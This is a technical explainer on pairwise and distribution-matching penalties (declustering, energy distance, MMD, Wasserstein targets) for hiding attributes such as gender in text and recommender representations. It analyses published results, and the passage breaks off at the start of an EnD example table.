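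$$(2p-1)\bigl(p\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 - (1-p)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0\bigr) - p(1-p)\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

At $p = \tfrac12$ this is $-\tfrac14 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, as before. For the corrected penalty, all the signs flip.

With the gender split of the German Trustpilot reviews, $p = 0.752$, and no other attribute, the corrected penalty is

$$-0.379\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 + 0.125\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 + 0.186\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

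The encoder can lower the penalty by bringing the two groups' averages together, but also by spreading out the larger group and pulling the smaller one closer together. A random partner usually comes from the larger group, so members of that group are mostly paired with people of the same gender and move away from them. Members of the smaller group are mostly paired with people of the other gender and move towards them, so they end up bunched in the middle of the larger group.

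Suppose both groups' 32-number vectors have the same average and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, so that no attacker can tell the groups apart. The corrected penalty is then −8.1. If the smaller group's standard deviation falls to 0.5, the attacker is almost always right, but the penalty falls to −11.1, so the encoder that leaks more has the lower loss.

For an LSTM, whose final state contains only numbers between −1 and 1, the penalty is lowest in an even more extreme arrangement, where all members of the smaller group share one vector at the centre of the space and the vectors of the larger group lie at the corners around it. Gender can then be read perfectly from the vectors. The task loss works against this arrangement. A lack of information does too, because an encoder can spread men and women differently only as far as the text reveals the writer's gender, which the German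 reviews hardly do. But when Coavoux and colleagues added the gender and age tokens to the reviews, they gave the encoder all the information it needed.

If everyone in the training set belongs to one group, $p$ is 1 and the penalty depends only on the spread of the vectors. The corrected penalty then pushes all the vectors apart and the printed one pulls them all together, but neither effect has anything to do with privacy.

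### Weights that allow for unequal groups

The imbalance comes from subtracting a fixed 0.5. Székely and Rizzo describe a statistic that replaces it with an average taken from the data. Their *distance covariance* measures whether two quantities depend on each other, using only the distances between pairs. Applied to representations and private attributes, it takes three steps:

1. Make a table of $\ell(z_i, z_j)$ for every pair of examples.
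2. Subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, and add back the average of the whole table.
3. Do the same for the distances between representations, multiply the two tables entry by entry, and average the products.

The average is the same if only one of the two tables is centred. The centred value of $\ell$ can therefore replace $\ell - 0.5$ as the factor in a pairwise penalty. For one binary attribute, this value is $-2(1-p)^2$ for two members of group 1, $-2p^2$ for two members of group 0, and $2p(1-p)$ for a mixed pair. With squared distances between the representations, the spreads cancel for every value of $p$, and the average penalty becomes $4p^2(1-p)^2\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$.

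The table compares the factors for the gender split in the German reviews. A positive factor pulls a pair together, and a negative one pushes it apart.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Printed | Corrected | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the larger group | 57% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| Both from the smaller group | 6% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.13 |
| One from each | 37% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.37 |

When the groups are equal in size, the centred and corrected factors are identical. A developer can get a similar effect by drawing $x$ and $x'$ so that each group is equally likely. Centring also works for attributes with many values, such as age in years, where the difference between two ages can replace $\ell$.

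### Leaving out the square

Neither repair helps with groups that have equal averages and different shapes. For that, the penalty needs a different function of distance, and using the plain distance instead of its square is enough. With a corrected sign and groups of equal size, the average penalty is then

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \tfrac18\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - \tfrac18\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert = \tfrac18\,\mathcal{E}(X, Y)$$

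where $X$ and $X'$ are the vectors of two random women, $Y$ and $Y'$ are those of two random men, and

$$\mathcal{E}(X, Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert$$

Székely and Rizzo call $\mathcal{E}$ the *energy distance*. They prove that it is never negative and is zero only when $X$ and $Y$ have the same distribution. In that case, no attacker can do better than the majority baseline using the representation alone.

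The energy distance is positive for both examples that the squared penalty did not detect. For the four clusters, same-gender pairs are 0.71 apart on average and mixed pairs are exactly 1 apart, so $\mathcal{E} = 2 - 0.71 - 0.71 \approx 0.59$. For the vectors of 32 numbers with unequal spreads, $\mathcal{E}$ is about 0.64.

The energy distance still responds more strongly to a difference in averages than to a difference in spread. If both genders had a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 32 numbers, their averages would have to be about 5.4 apart for an attacker to reach the same 99.7% accuracy. The energy distance would then be about 3.3, five times as large as for the difference in spread. Training would probably remove the difference in averages well before it removed an equally revealing difference in spread.

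Székely and Rizzo show that raising the distance to any power above 0 and below 2 gives a quantity that is zero only when the distributions are equal. This fails when the distance is squared. *DISCO analysis* (2010) uses exponents above 0 and up to and including 2 to divide the variation in a data set into variation within groups and variation between them. An exponent of 2 gives the ordinary analysis of variance, a standard test for whether groups have equal averages.

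In experiments with artificial data, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, tested how well different exponents detect a difference between two samples. Lower exponents were more sensitive to fine detail. When the test compared a normal distribution with a copy that had small, regular ripples added, an exponent of one third or less detected even fine ripples almost without error, and did far better than an exponent of 1. Higher exponents did better when the averages differed in one dimension and the other dimensions were noise, so a developer who worries mainly about linear attackers might reasonably keep an exponent of 2.

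Leaving out the square doesn't solve the problem of unequal groups. With a share $p$ in the group of $X$, the average of the corrected penalty is

$$\tfrac12 p(1-p)\,\mathcal{E}(X, Y) - \tfrac12(2p-1)\bigl(p\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert\bigr)$$

so the encoder can still lower it by spreading out the larger group. Centred factors solve this problem as well, and turn the average into $2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathcal{E}(X, Y)$.

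### Maximum mean discrepancy

Machine-learning researchers more often compare distributions with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\lVert f \rVert \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}[f(Y)]$$

The function $f$ gives every vector a score, much as an attacker's classifier would. MMD is the largest gap between the groups' average scores that any function in a certain family can produce, subject to a limit on the function's size $\lVert f \rVert$. Without this limit, multiplying $f$ by a large number could make the gap arbitrarily large. A *kernel* $k(r, r')$, which measures how similar two vectors are, determines the family and the size of each function in it.

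There is no need to search for the best $f$, because the square of MMD depends only on pairs:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y)$$

This is the average similarity within the groups minus the similarity between them. With the inner product $k(r, r') = r^\top r'$ as the kernel, the scores are weighted sums of a vector's entries, and MMD is $\lVert \Delta \rVert$. For groups of equal size, the corrected declustering penalty is then a quarter of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$.

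Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that the energy distance is also an MMD. For the kernel

$$k(r, r') = \tfrac12\bigl(\lVert r \rVert + \lVert r' \rVert - \lVert r - r' \rVert\bigr)$$

they show that $\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The result covers other exponents as well, so a pairwise penalty on distances and a penalty on MMD can be the same thing in different notation.

The most common choice in machine learning is the Gaussian kernel, $k(r, r') = \exp(-\lVert r - r' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets the distance over which two vectors count as similar. It is a *characteristic* kernel. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that for such kernels MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

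Replacing the squared distance with this kernel gives the printed formula the right sign, because the kernel is large for close vectors. The penalty becomes $\alpha(0.5 - \ell)\,k(r, r')$, which is high when two people share attributes and have similar vectors. For one attribute and groups of equal size, its average is $\tfrac18 \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$. Its gradient is strongest for pairs at a distance of $\sigma$ and almost vanishes for pairs much further apart. The kernel penalty is closer to Coavoux and colleagues' description than either version of the squared penalty is.

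The table compares the three functions of the distance $d$ between two vectors. Each has the sign that pushes apart the vectors of people with the same attribute. The averages are for one attribute and groups of equal size, and they leave out $\alpha$.

| Function | Push on a pair with the same attribute | Average penalty | Zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, $d^2$ | Grows with distance | $\tfrac14 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ | Group averages are equal |
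| Distance, $d$ | Equally strong at any distance | $\tfrac18\,\mathcal{E}$ | Group distributions are equal |
| Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ | Strongest at $d = \sigma$, then fades | $\tfrac18\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$ | Group distributions are equal |

Sejdinovic and colleagues compared the plain distance with a Gaussian kernel whose $\sigma$ was the median distance between points. The two did about equally well at detecting a difference in averages. The Gaussian kernel was much better at detecting a difference in variance along one dimension, but its advantage shrank as they added dimensions, until both did poorly. So in a representation with hundreds of entries, a penalty may hardly respond to a difference confined to a few of them.

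A small but positive value of any of these quantities is weak evidence of privacy, because they all depend on scale. Dividing every representation by 100 divides the energy distance by 100 and $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ by 10,000. The task classifier and an attacker can both compensate with larger weights, so an encoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking its vectors without losing any information. One remedy is to divide by a measure of overall variation, as analysis of variance does when it compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. *Distance correlation*, the normalised form of distance covariance, also does this, and Sejdinovic and colleagues note that rescaling the data leaves it unchanged.

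### Noise from single pairs

These averages describe what the penalty does over many steps, but at each step Coavoux and colleagues use only one random partner per text. For sentiment, they train for eight passes over the data, so even with a new partner on every pass, a German review is paired with only eight of the 12,595 others.

The gradient from one pair can be far from the average. In the example with 128 coordinates, two vectors are typically about 16 apart, so the gradient from one pair has length about $16\alpha$. The average gradient, $\tfrac12 \alpha \Delta$, has length $0.5\alpha$. This useful part is about 32 times shorter than the gradient from one pair, and the rest is noise from coordinates unrelated to gender. The noise averages out over training, but it takes about a thousand pairs to reduce it to the size of the useful part.

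Using all the pairs in a batch, the set of texts processed in one step, is much more efficient. Encoding 64 texts and a partner for each gives 64 separate pairs, but the same 128 vectors form 8,128 pairs in total. *B-tests* (2013) compares two similar options for estimating MMD. Averaging over separate pairs takes computation proportional to the number of examples. Using every pair takes computation proportional to the square of that number, but no unbiased estimate from the same examples has a lower variance. According to *B-tests*, separate pairs usually detect more for the same amount of computation when data is plentiful. In training, however, running the encoder takes far more computation than comparing its outputs, so a developer would normally want to use every pair.

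With squared distances, the penalty depends only on $\Delta$, so the developer doesn't need to compare pairs. They can average the women's vectors and the men's vectors in the batch and subtract one average from the other. With 64 women and 64 men in the same example, the noise in this difference has a length of about 2 and the true difference has a length of 1, so the noise is about twice the size of the signal instead of 32 times.

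Squaring the difference between batch averages introduces an error of its own, because the noise adds to the result and never subtracts from it. In the example, the expected value is about 5, although $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ is 1. The excess is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1/64 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0/64$, so a penalty on this estimate also shrinks the spread of both groups, which brings back the problem of scale. An unbiased estimate avoids this by leaving out the comparison of each vector with itself. For $n$ women with vectors $X_i$ and $m$ men with vectors $Y_j$, *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* gives it as

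$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne i'} k(X_i, X_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \ne j'} k(Y_j, Y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(X_i, Y_j)$$

The unbiased estimate averages each kind of pair separately, so unequal group sizes don't distort it. It can be negative by chance when the groups are nearly alike, which is one reason Székely and Rizzo prefer the biased version for statistical tests. A negative value does no harm in training, because only the gradient matters.

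## Did pairwise penalties stop attackers in text and recommender models?

In text classifiers, declustering hardly changed what an attacker could infer from ordinary reviews. It had larger effects on news articles and on reviews that stated the writer's gender and age, but one of them was a large loss of privacy. In recommender systems, a similar pairwise penalty made one kind of attacker fail but let another identify users' gender almost without error.

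### Declustering and two adversarial defences

Coavoux and colleagues compared declustering with two kinds of adversarial training. In adversarial classification, the simulated attacker predicts the private attributes. In adversarial generation, the attacker tries to reconstruct the original text from the representation, one character at a time, so the developer doesn't need to specify which facts are private.

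They did little tuning. For declustering they set $\alpha$ to 0.1, and for the adversarial methods they gave both terms of the loss a weight of 1 and tried no other weights. For each method they kept the network with the best task accuracy on the development set, regardless of its privacy. As they point out, a developer could instead keep the most accurate network among those that reach a chosen level of privacy.

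The table gives task accuracy in per cent and the privacy score multiplied by 100. "No leak" is the score when the attacker only matches the majority baseline. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, then the change in privacy. "Tagged" reviews begin with two tokens that state the writer's gender and age group.

| Texts | Accuracy, undefended | Privacy, undefended | No leak | Declustering | Adversarial classification | Adversarial generation |
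|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Germany | 85.5 | 32.1 | 36.9 | −1.7 / +2.2 | +0.3 / +0.5 | −0.8 / +0.9 |
| Reviews, Denmark | 82.3 | 37.3 | 40.0 | −0.2 / −0.1 | −0.6 / +0.6 | −0.1 / −0.3 |
| Reviews, France | 72.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 | −0.3 / −0.1 | +1.8 / −0.1 | +1.9 / −0.4 |
| Reviews, UK | 86.9 | 40.1 | 42.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.2 / +1.0 | 0.0 / +1.2 |
| Reviews, US | 84.5 | 36.1 | 36.4 | +0.3 / +0.5 | −1.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +0.1 |
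| Tagged, Germany | 85.1 | 32.2 | 36.9 | −0.8 / +1.9 | −0.6 / −0.3 | −1.3 / +0.6 |
| Tagged, Denmark | 82.6 | 28.1 | 40.0 | −0.3 / +7.6 | −0.2 / +4.4 | −0.1 / +6.0 |
| Tagged, France | 75.1 | 41.1 | 44.4 | −1.5 / −18.2 | −0.8 / +0.7 | −1.4 / −6.4 |
| Tagged, UK | 87.0 | 39.3 | 42.2 | −0.1 / +0.3 | −0.5 / +0.9 | −0.2 / +0.2 |
| Tagged, US | 85.0 | 33.9 | 36.4 | +0.7 / +2.2 | −0.1 / +2.6 | −0.2 / +1.8 |
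| Blog posts | 58.3 | 40.8 | 49.8 | −0.2 / +1.2 | −0.8 / +3.4 | +1.1 / +0.9 |
| AG news | 76.5 | 33.7 | – | −2.5 / +8.6 | −14.5 / +14.5 | +0.2 / −7.8 |
| Deutsche Welle | 44.3 | 78.3 | – | −5.4 / +18.4 | −5.7 / +21.7 | +5.9 / +13.1 |

On untagged reviews, declustering changed privacy by between −0.1 and +2.2 points. The undefended US network leaked at most 0.3 points, so there was almost nothing to remove. The Danish, French and British networks each leaked between 2 and 4 points, and declustering removed none of it. In Germany, declustering improved privacy by 2.2 points, nearly half of the leak, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, a quarter of the network's advantage over always guessing the most common rating. With 1,574 test reviews, the German privacy gain is also slightly less than two standard errors, if the two attackers' mistakes are independent.

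Declustering's best and worst results on reviews both came from tagged reviews. In Denmark, the attacker's average accuracy fell from 71.9% to 64.3%, compared with a baseline of 60.0%. In France, the attacker's average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 77.1%.

Neither of the penalty's known flaws explains the French result well. The printed sign rewards an encoder for separating the groups, which the tags would have made easy, so if the experiments had used that sign, privacy should have fallen in all five countries. It rose in four, which is some evidence that the code used the corrected sign. The corrected penalty has a different flaw, which is that it rewards an encoder for spreading out the larger group. But men and women are almost as unevenly split in the Danish reviews as in the French ones, and much more unevenly in the German ones, and privacy rose in both countries.

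Chance differences between training runs may be a better explanation. The undefended French network apparently discarded most of the information in the tags, since the attacker beat the baseline by only about three points. The network trained with declustering evidently kept the information from at least one tag. An attacker that read one attribute perfectly and guessed the other would average between 75% and 81%.

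Undefended networks also vary a lot in how much information about the tags they keep. The attacker averaged 66.1% on the undefended US network in the table, but its best results on undefended US networks of any size were 81.3% for gender and 74.9% for age. Coavoux and colleagues report one result for each setting and no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much of the Danish gain or the French loss is due to the penalty.

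For blog posts, where gender leaked most, declustering raised privacy by 1.2 of a possible 9 points. That is less than the standard error with 642 test posts.

The effects on news articles were much larger. Declustering raised privacy by 8.6 points on AG news and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On Deutsche Welle, it raised privacy by 18.4 points and lowered accuracy by 5.4. Adversarial classification hid the names even better, but on AG news it left the topic classifier only about 4 points above the majority baseline. Coavoux and colleagues attribute these losses in accuracy to the strong correlation between the names in an article and its topic.

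The news scores probably overstate the protection. On Deutsche Welle, adversarial classification reduced the attacker's F-score to zero. An attacker that never names anyone gets that score, even if the vectors could still be used to tell that some names are more likely than others.

Coavoux and colleagues recommend adversarial classification in most cases, because its gains were steadier and it needed the least computation. In the table, it lowered privacy by at most 0.3 points, compared with 7.8 for adversarial generation and 18.2 for declustering.

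### A pairwise penalty on recommender systems

Many recommender systems store a separate vector for each user and each film, whereas a text encoder computes every vector with the same weights. Training adjusts the stored vectors until a user's vector matches those of the films that person watched. Training doesn't use the users' gender, but people with similar tastes get similar vectors, and taste is related to gender.

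Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, tried to remove gender from such vectors after training. They assumed that the operator no longer has the ratings and can use only the vectors and the users' gender. Their first method, the *user-to-user loss*, is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij}\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i \lVert \theta_i - \theta_i^* \rVert^2$$

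where $\theta_i$ is the new vector of user $i$ and $\theta_i^*$ is the old one. The factor $d_{ij}$ is 1 if users $i$ and $j$ differ in gender and 0 if they don't. The first term pulls women's and men's vectors together. The second keeps every vector near its old position, so that the recommendations stay useful. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0001.

Unlike declustering, this loss ignores same-gender pairs, so it has no term to cancel the spread within each group. These spreads usually make up most of the squared distance between a woman's vector and a man's, so training can lower the loss most by shrinking all the vectors towards a single point.

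Li and colleagues attacked the new vectors with two classifiers, a small neural network and XGBoost. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Each tree applies a few tests, such as whether the fifth number in the vector is above 0.2.

The smallest of the three data sets, MovieLens-100K, contains 100,000 film ratings by 273 women and 670 men. A recommendation model called NMF (neural matrix factorisation), trained on this data, represented each user with 16 numbers. After the update, the neural attacker's accuracy fell from 65% to 48%, and it gave almost everyone the same label. XGBoost's accuracy rose from 64% to 99%, and it reached at least 97% in the other five combinations of data set and recommendation model.

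Li and colleagues describe their results as averages over ten runs. But for NMF on this data set, the accuracies before and after the update are exact multiples of 1/110, which suggests they came from a single test on 110 users. That would be about a fifth of a balanced set of 273 women and 273 men, where guessing would be right half the time. An accuracy of 99% would then mean that the attacker misclassified one user.

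### The reproduction

Much the same team later repeated the experiments with new software. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the attackers' accuracy on vectors from NMF and from LightGCN, a model that also uses the network of links between users and items. The third data set, LFM-2B, records which music people listened to. The table includes the *distribution loss*, a second method from the 2023 study. All figures are percentages.

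| Data and model | Neural attacker: before | User-to-user | Distribution | XGBoost: before | User-to-user | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, NMF | 66 | 50 | 45 | 65 | 99 | 38 |
| MovieLens-1M, NMF | 76 | 60 | 42 | 72 | 100 | 48 |
| LFM-2B, NMF | 65 | 64 | 56 | 64 | 80 | 55 |
| MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | 63 | 57 | 43 | 62 | 98 | 41 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 72 | 66 | 66 | 68 | 99 | 57 |
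| LFM-2B, LightGCN | 65 | 61 | 46 | 60 | 98 | 48 |

XGBoost again identified gender almost perfectly in five of the six cases. Even the neural attacker did better against the user-to-user loss than it had in the original study.

Recommendation quality also fell more in the reproduction than in the original study. Both studies measured it with NDCG@10, which is higher when items that a user chose appear near the top of a list of ten. For NMF on MovieLens-100K, the user-to-user loss lowered this score by 21% in the reproduction, from 0.369 to 0.290, but by less than 3% in the original study, from 0.418 to 0.407. The exception in the table, NMF on LFM-2B, is also the case where the score hardly changed, from 0.681 to 0.677, so the penalty probably moved those vectors much less.

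### Why XGBoost succeeded where the neural network failed

Li and colleagues found that the user-to-user loss had squeezed the vectors for women and men into two very narrow, "needle-shaped" distributions near the original average. They suggest that a neural network has trouble telling these distributions apart, whereas XGBoost can overfit to their averages in the training set and so recognise them in the test set.

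Overfitting is an odd explanation for XGBoost's success on users it had never seen. If XGBoost can predict those users' gender, their vectors must contain that information, and more clearly than before the update. The update can add it because it uses every user's gender, including that of the test users, to decide where to move their vectors. A text encoder can't do this with a new review unless a tag states the writer's gender.

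The neural attacker may have failed simply because the differences between vectors had become so small. A decision tree only checks whether a number is above or below a threshold, so shrinking all the vectors doesn't affect it. A neural network needs large weights to magnify small differences, and Li and colleagues set the penalty on large weights to ten thousand times their software's default. A neural attacker that first rescaled the vectors might have done much better.

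### How unequal groups could write gender into the vectors

The narrowness of the distributions doesn't explain why women and men would remain distinguishable within them. One possible reason follows from the loss itself. Let group 1 have $n_1$ users and group 2 have $n_2$, and write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the average vectors after the update and $m_1^*$ and $m_2^*$ for those before it. The double sum counts each mixed pair twice. At the minimum, the gradient for a user $i$ in group 1 is therefore

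$$4n_2(\theta_i - m_2) + 2\alpha(\theta_i - \theta_i^*) = 0$$

which gives

$$\theta_i = \frac{2n_2\,m_2 + \alpha\,\theta_i^*}{2n_2 + \alpha}$$

Every vector in group 1 is a mixture of the same point, $m_2$, and its own old position. Averaging over the group and subtracting shows how far each user ends up from the group's average:

$$\theta_i - m_1 = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2n_2}\,(\theta_i^* - m_1^*)$$

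For group 2, the factor is $\alpha/(\alpha + 2n_1)$. When the penalty is strong ($\alpha$ is small compared with the group sizes), the factor is roughly proportional to $1/n_2$ for group 1 and $1/n_1$ for group 2. Distances shrink more within the smaller group because more users of the other gender pull on each of its members.

MovieLens-100K has 273 women and 670 men, so if both groups' vectors started out equally scattered, the men's would end up $670/273 \approx 2.5$ times as widely scattered as the women's. An attacker could then guess "woman" for vectors close to the common centre and "man" for the rest. If each vector has 16 normally distributed numbers and the group averages are equal, the best such rule is right about 99% of the time on a balanced test set. XGBoost was right just as often, but this could be a coincidence, because it has to learn the rule from a limited number of examples.

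The difference between the averages doesn't disappear either. Solving the equations for both groups together gives

$$m_1 - m_2 = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2(n_1 + n_2)}\,(m_1^* - m_2^*)$$

If an attacker multiplied the new vectors by $2(n_1+n_2)/\alpha$, the two groups' averages would be as far apart as before the update, with the women scattered 1.4 times as widely as before and the men 3.5 times. In exact arithmetic, the update only rescales and shifts each group, so it removes nothing that distinguishes one woman from another.

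Training probably stopped well short of this minimum. To reach it with $\alpha = 0.0001$, the women's distances from their average would have to shrink by a factor of more than ten million, which is about the limit of what 32-bit numbers can represent. But the difference in scatter is even greater earlier in training. If gradient descent takes small steps, distances within each group shrink at a rate proportional to the size of the other group. By the time the men's distances have fallen to a tenth of their original size, the women's have fallen to $0.1^{2.45}$, or about a 280th, which leaves the men about 28 times as widely scattered as the women.

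This explanation is untested. Li and colleagues show the distributions as histograms but give no figures for each group's scatter. They may also have balanced the groups before applying the loss, in which case $n_1 = n_2$ and the effect disappears. Running the update on equal numbers of women and men would be a simple test. The distance between the averages would then halve relative to the scatter, so XGBoost should do worse than it did on the original vectors. If it still reached 99%, the explanation would be wrong.

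### The distribution loss

Li and colleagues' distribution loss replaces the sum over mixed pairs with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the women's vectors and the men's. MMD also depends on how much the groups differ in scatter, so shrinking one group more than the other doesn't help lower the loss.

In the 2023 study, this loss stopped both attackers. On MovieLens-100K with NMF, the neural network attacker's accuracy fell to 52% and the XGBoost attacker's to 51%. NDCG stayed within 1.5% of its original value in five of the six combinations of data and model. Results were less uniform in the reproduction, where the neural network attacker's accuracy on MovieLens-1M with LightGCN only fell from 72% to 66%.

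Several of the reproduced accuracies are well below 50%, such as XGBoost's 38% on MovieLens-100K, but this doesn't make the vectors more private than random numbers. The loss matches the averages for women and men across all users, including those in the attacker's test set. If the women in the training set happen to lie slightly to one side of the men, the women in the test set must lie slightly to the other side for the overall averages to match. The attacker then learns a rule that is wrong on the test set more often than it is right.

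If this is the cause, the results near 50% may also slightly overstate the protection, because the match was based partly on the attacker's test users. The results also don't apply to people who join later, since a new user's vector comes from ordinary training and leaks as much as before until the operator runs the update again.

### What the successors changed

Later work by overlapping teams dropped the user-to-user loss and kept the idea of matching distributions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, extended it to attributes with more than two values. Matching every pair of groups takes 28 comparisons for eight countries. They instead compare each group with the whole population of users:

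$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_t, P^*), \qquad P^* = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t P_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of vectors in group $t$, $T$ is the number of groups, and $\beta_t$ is the group's share of all users. For two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$, this equals $\tfrac12\bigl(p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_1, P_2)$. The factor in front of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is always positive, so unlike in declustering, unequal group sizes don't create an incentive to spread out the larger group.

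Chen and colleagues also changed the term that protects the recommendations. The old term kept each vector close to its former position, but even a small move can change the recommendations a lot, while a large one may not change them at all. The new term takes each user's top 20 items from before the update and adds a penalty whenever one no longer outscores the next item on the list, or a random item from outside it, by a set margin. To compare the two terms, they added random noise to the vectors 300 times and measured how similar the recommendation lists stayed. The correlation with this similarity was −0.77 for the new term and −0.26 for the old one.

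With this change, the average drop in NDCG shrank from 4.9% to 1.9%. Retraining the whole model with the distribution loss, which requires the original ratings, lowered NDCG by 1.8%.

They gave the attacker 80% of the users to train on and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, for which guessing gives $1/T$. The results for NMF with a neural attacker were close to guessing for most attributes:

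| Data and attribute | Groups | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, gender | 2 | 50% | 76% | 50% |
| MovieLens-1M, age | 3 | 33% | 61% | 33% |
| LFM-2B, country | 8 | 12.5% | 43% | 12.5% |
| KuaiSAR, anonymised attribute | 2 | 50% | 82% | 56% |

On KuaiSAR, a dataset from a Chinese video app, six points of leakage remained. Chen and colleagues also tried to predict gender in MovieLens-1M with eight other kinds of classifier, including the nearest-neighbour attack and XGBoost. All scored between 46% and 51% after the update, compared with 63% to 76% before. These results are much stronger evidence than a single neural attacker's, especially since one such attacker had given a misleading result for the user-to-user loss.

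*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) moved the defence into training, so that the system can keep learning from the ratings while it hides the attribute. The model first trains only to make recommendations. After a few passes, the method computes a target distribution and pulls every group towards it. It measures how far each group is from the target with the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible sum of squared distances the points must move to turn one set into the other.

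The choice of target is a direct answer to the needles. If the only aim were to bring the groups together, a very compact target might hide gender along with most of the users' tastes. Feng and colleagues therefore choose the distribution $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t\,W_2^2(P_t, P) - \tau H(P)$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, $\lambda_t$ gives larger groups more weight, so that they move less, and $H$ is the entropy, which is higher for more spread-out distributions. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the method avoids compact targets.

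This reduced the neural attacker's balanced accuracy by an average of 28.9% of its original value across four data sets and three recommendation models, compared with 21.6% for the 2023 method. NDCG fell by 6.0% with this method and 8.5% with the 2023 method. XGBoost's balanced accuracy at predicting gender in MovieLens-1M fell from 71% to 53%.

The improvement is least certain on Last.fm-360K, the largest data set, with 130,046 users. The 2023 method barely affected the attack there, leaving balanced accuracy for gender at 70 to 72%. NDCG for gender was also unchanged to the reported precision, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to move the vectors much. A stronger setting might have worked. Feng and colleagues' method reduced the attack's accuracy to the level of guessing for two of the recommendation models, but only from 73% to 64% for LightGCN.

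Other figures in the same study suggest that some of the protection is fragile. Balanced accuracy for gender rose steadily from 50.0% to 53.3% as the attacker's share of MovieLens-1M users grew from 20% to 80%, although Feng and colleagues call their defence insensitive to how much data the attacker has. For LightGCN on the same data, the main results give 50%, but a later test of how often to recompute the target gives 58% for what appears to be the same setting. Training only brings the groups' distributions close together, so some leakage can remain.

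Real users have several private attributes. Chen and colleagues summed the losses for two attributes, which reduced the attackers' combined balanced accuracy by 32 to 36% and changed NDCG by −3.1% to +1.6%. *LEGO* (2025) is about hiding several attributes and assumes an attacker who trains a separate classifier for each one, using only the user's vector. Such an attacker would miss an attribute that can be read only by someone who already knows another, as in the earlier example of age and gender.

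## Do penalties that also use task labels or whole distributions remove more?

Penalties that use the task label can hide an attribute while harming task performance less than declustering does. A penalty that matches whole distributions would hide the attribute completely if training reached the exact minimum, but in practice training stops well short of it. In the clearest test, on coloured digits, a nearest-neighbour attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

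Most of these methods come from research on *debiasing*, which tries to stop a classifier from relying on an attribute that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. Debiasing researchers therefore usually test the classifier's accuracy or fairness, and only some have also trained an attacker.

### EnD: separate by attribute, join by label

Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, add two terms to the training loss. Both depend on the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The *disentangling* term is

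$$R_\perp = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_{i,j:\;z_i = z_j = b} |s_{ij}|$$

where $B$ is the number of values the private attribute can take and $n_b$ is the number of examples in the batch with value $b$. It is lowest when examples with the same attribute are nearly at right angles to one another. The *entangling* term is

$$R_\parallel = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|J(i)|}\sum_{j \in J(i)} s_{ij}, \qquad J(i) = \{\,j : y_j = y_i,\; z_j \ne z_i\,\}$$

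so it compares each example only with those that have the same task label and a different attribute. It is zero when all such pairs point in the same direction. Training minimises the task loss plus $\alpha R_\perp + \beta R_\parallel$.

Suppose four reviews have vectors of length 1. The vector for a woman's positive review points at 0°, a woman's negative one at 30°, a man's positive one at 60° and a man's negative one at 90°. A straight line can separate the women's reviews from the men's, but not the positive reviews from the negative ones.

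| Pair | Term that acts on it | Similarity at the start | Similarity at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
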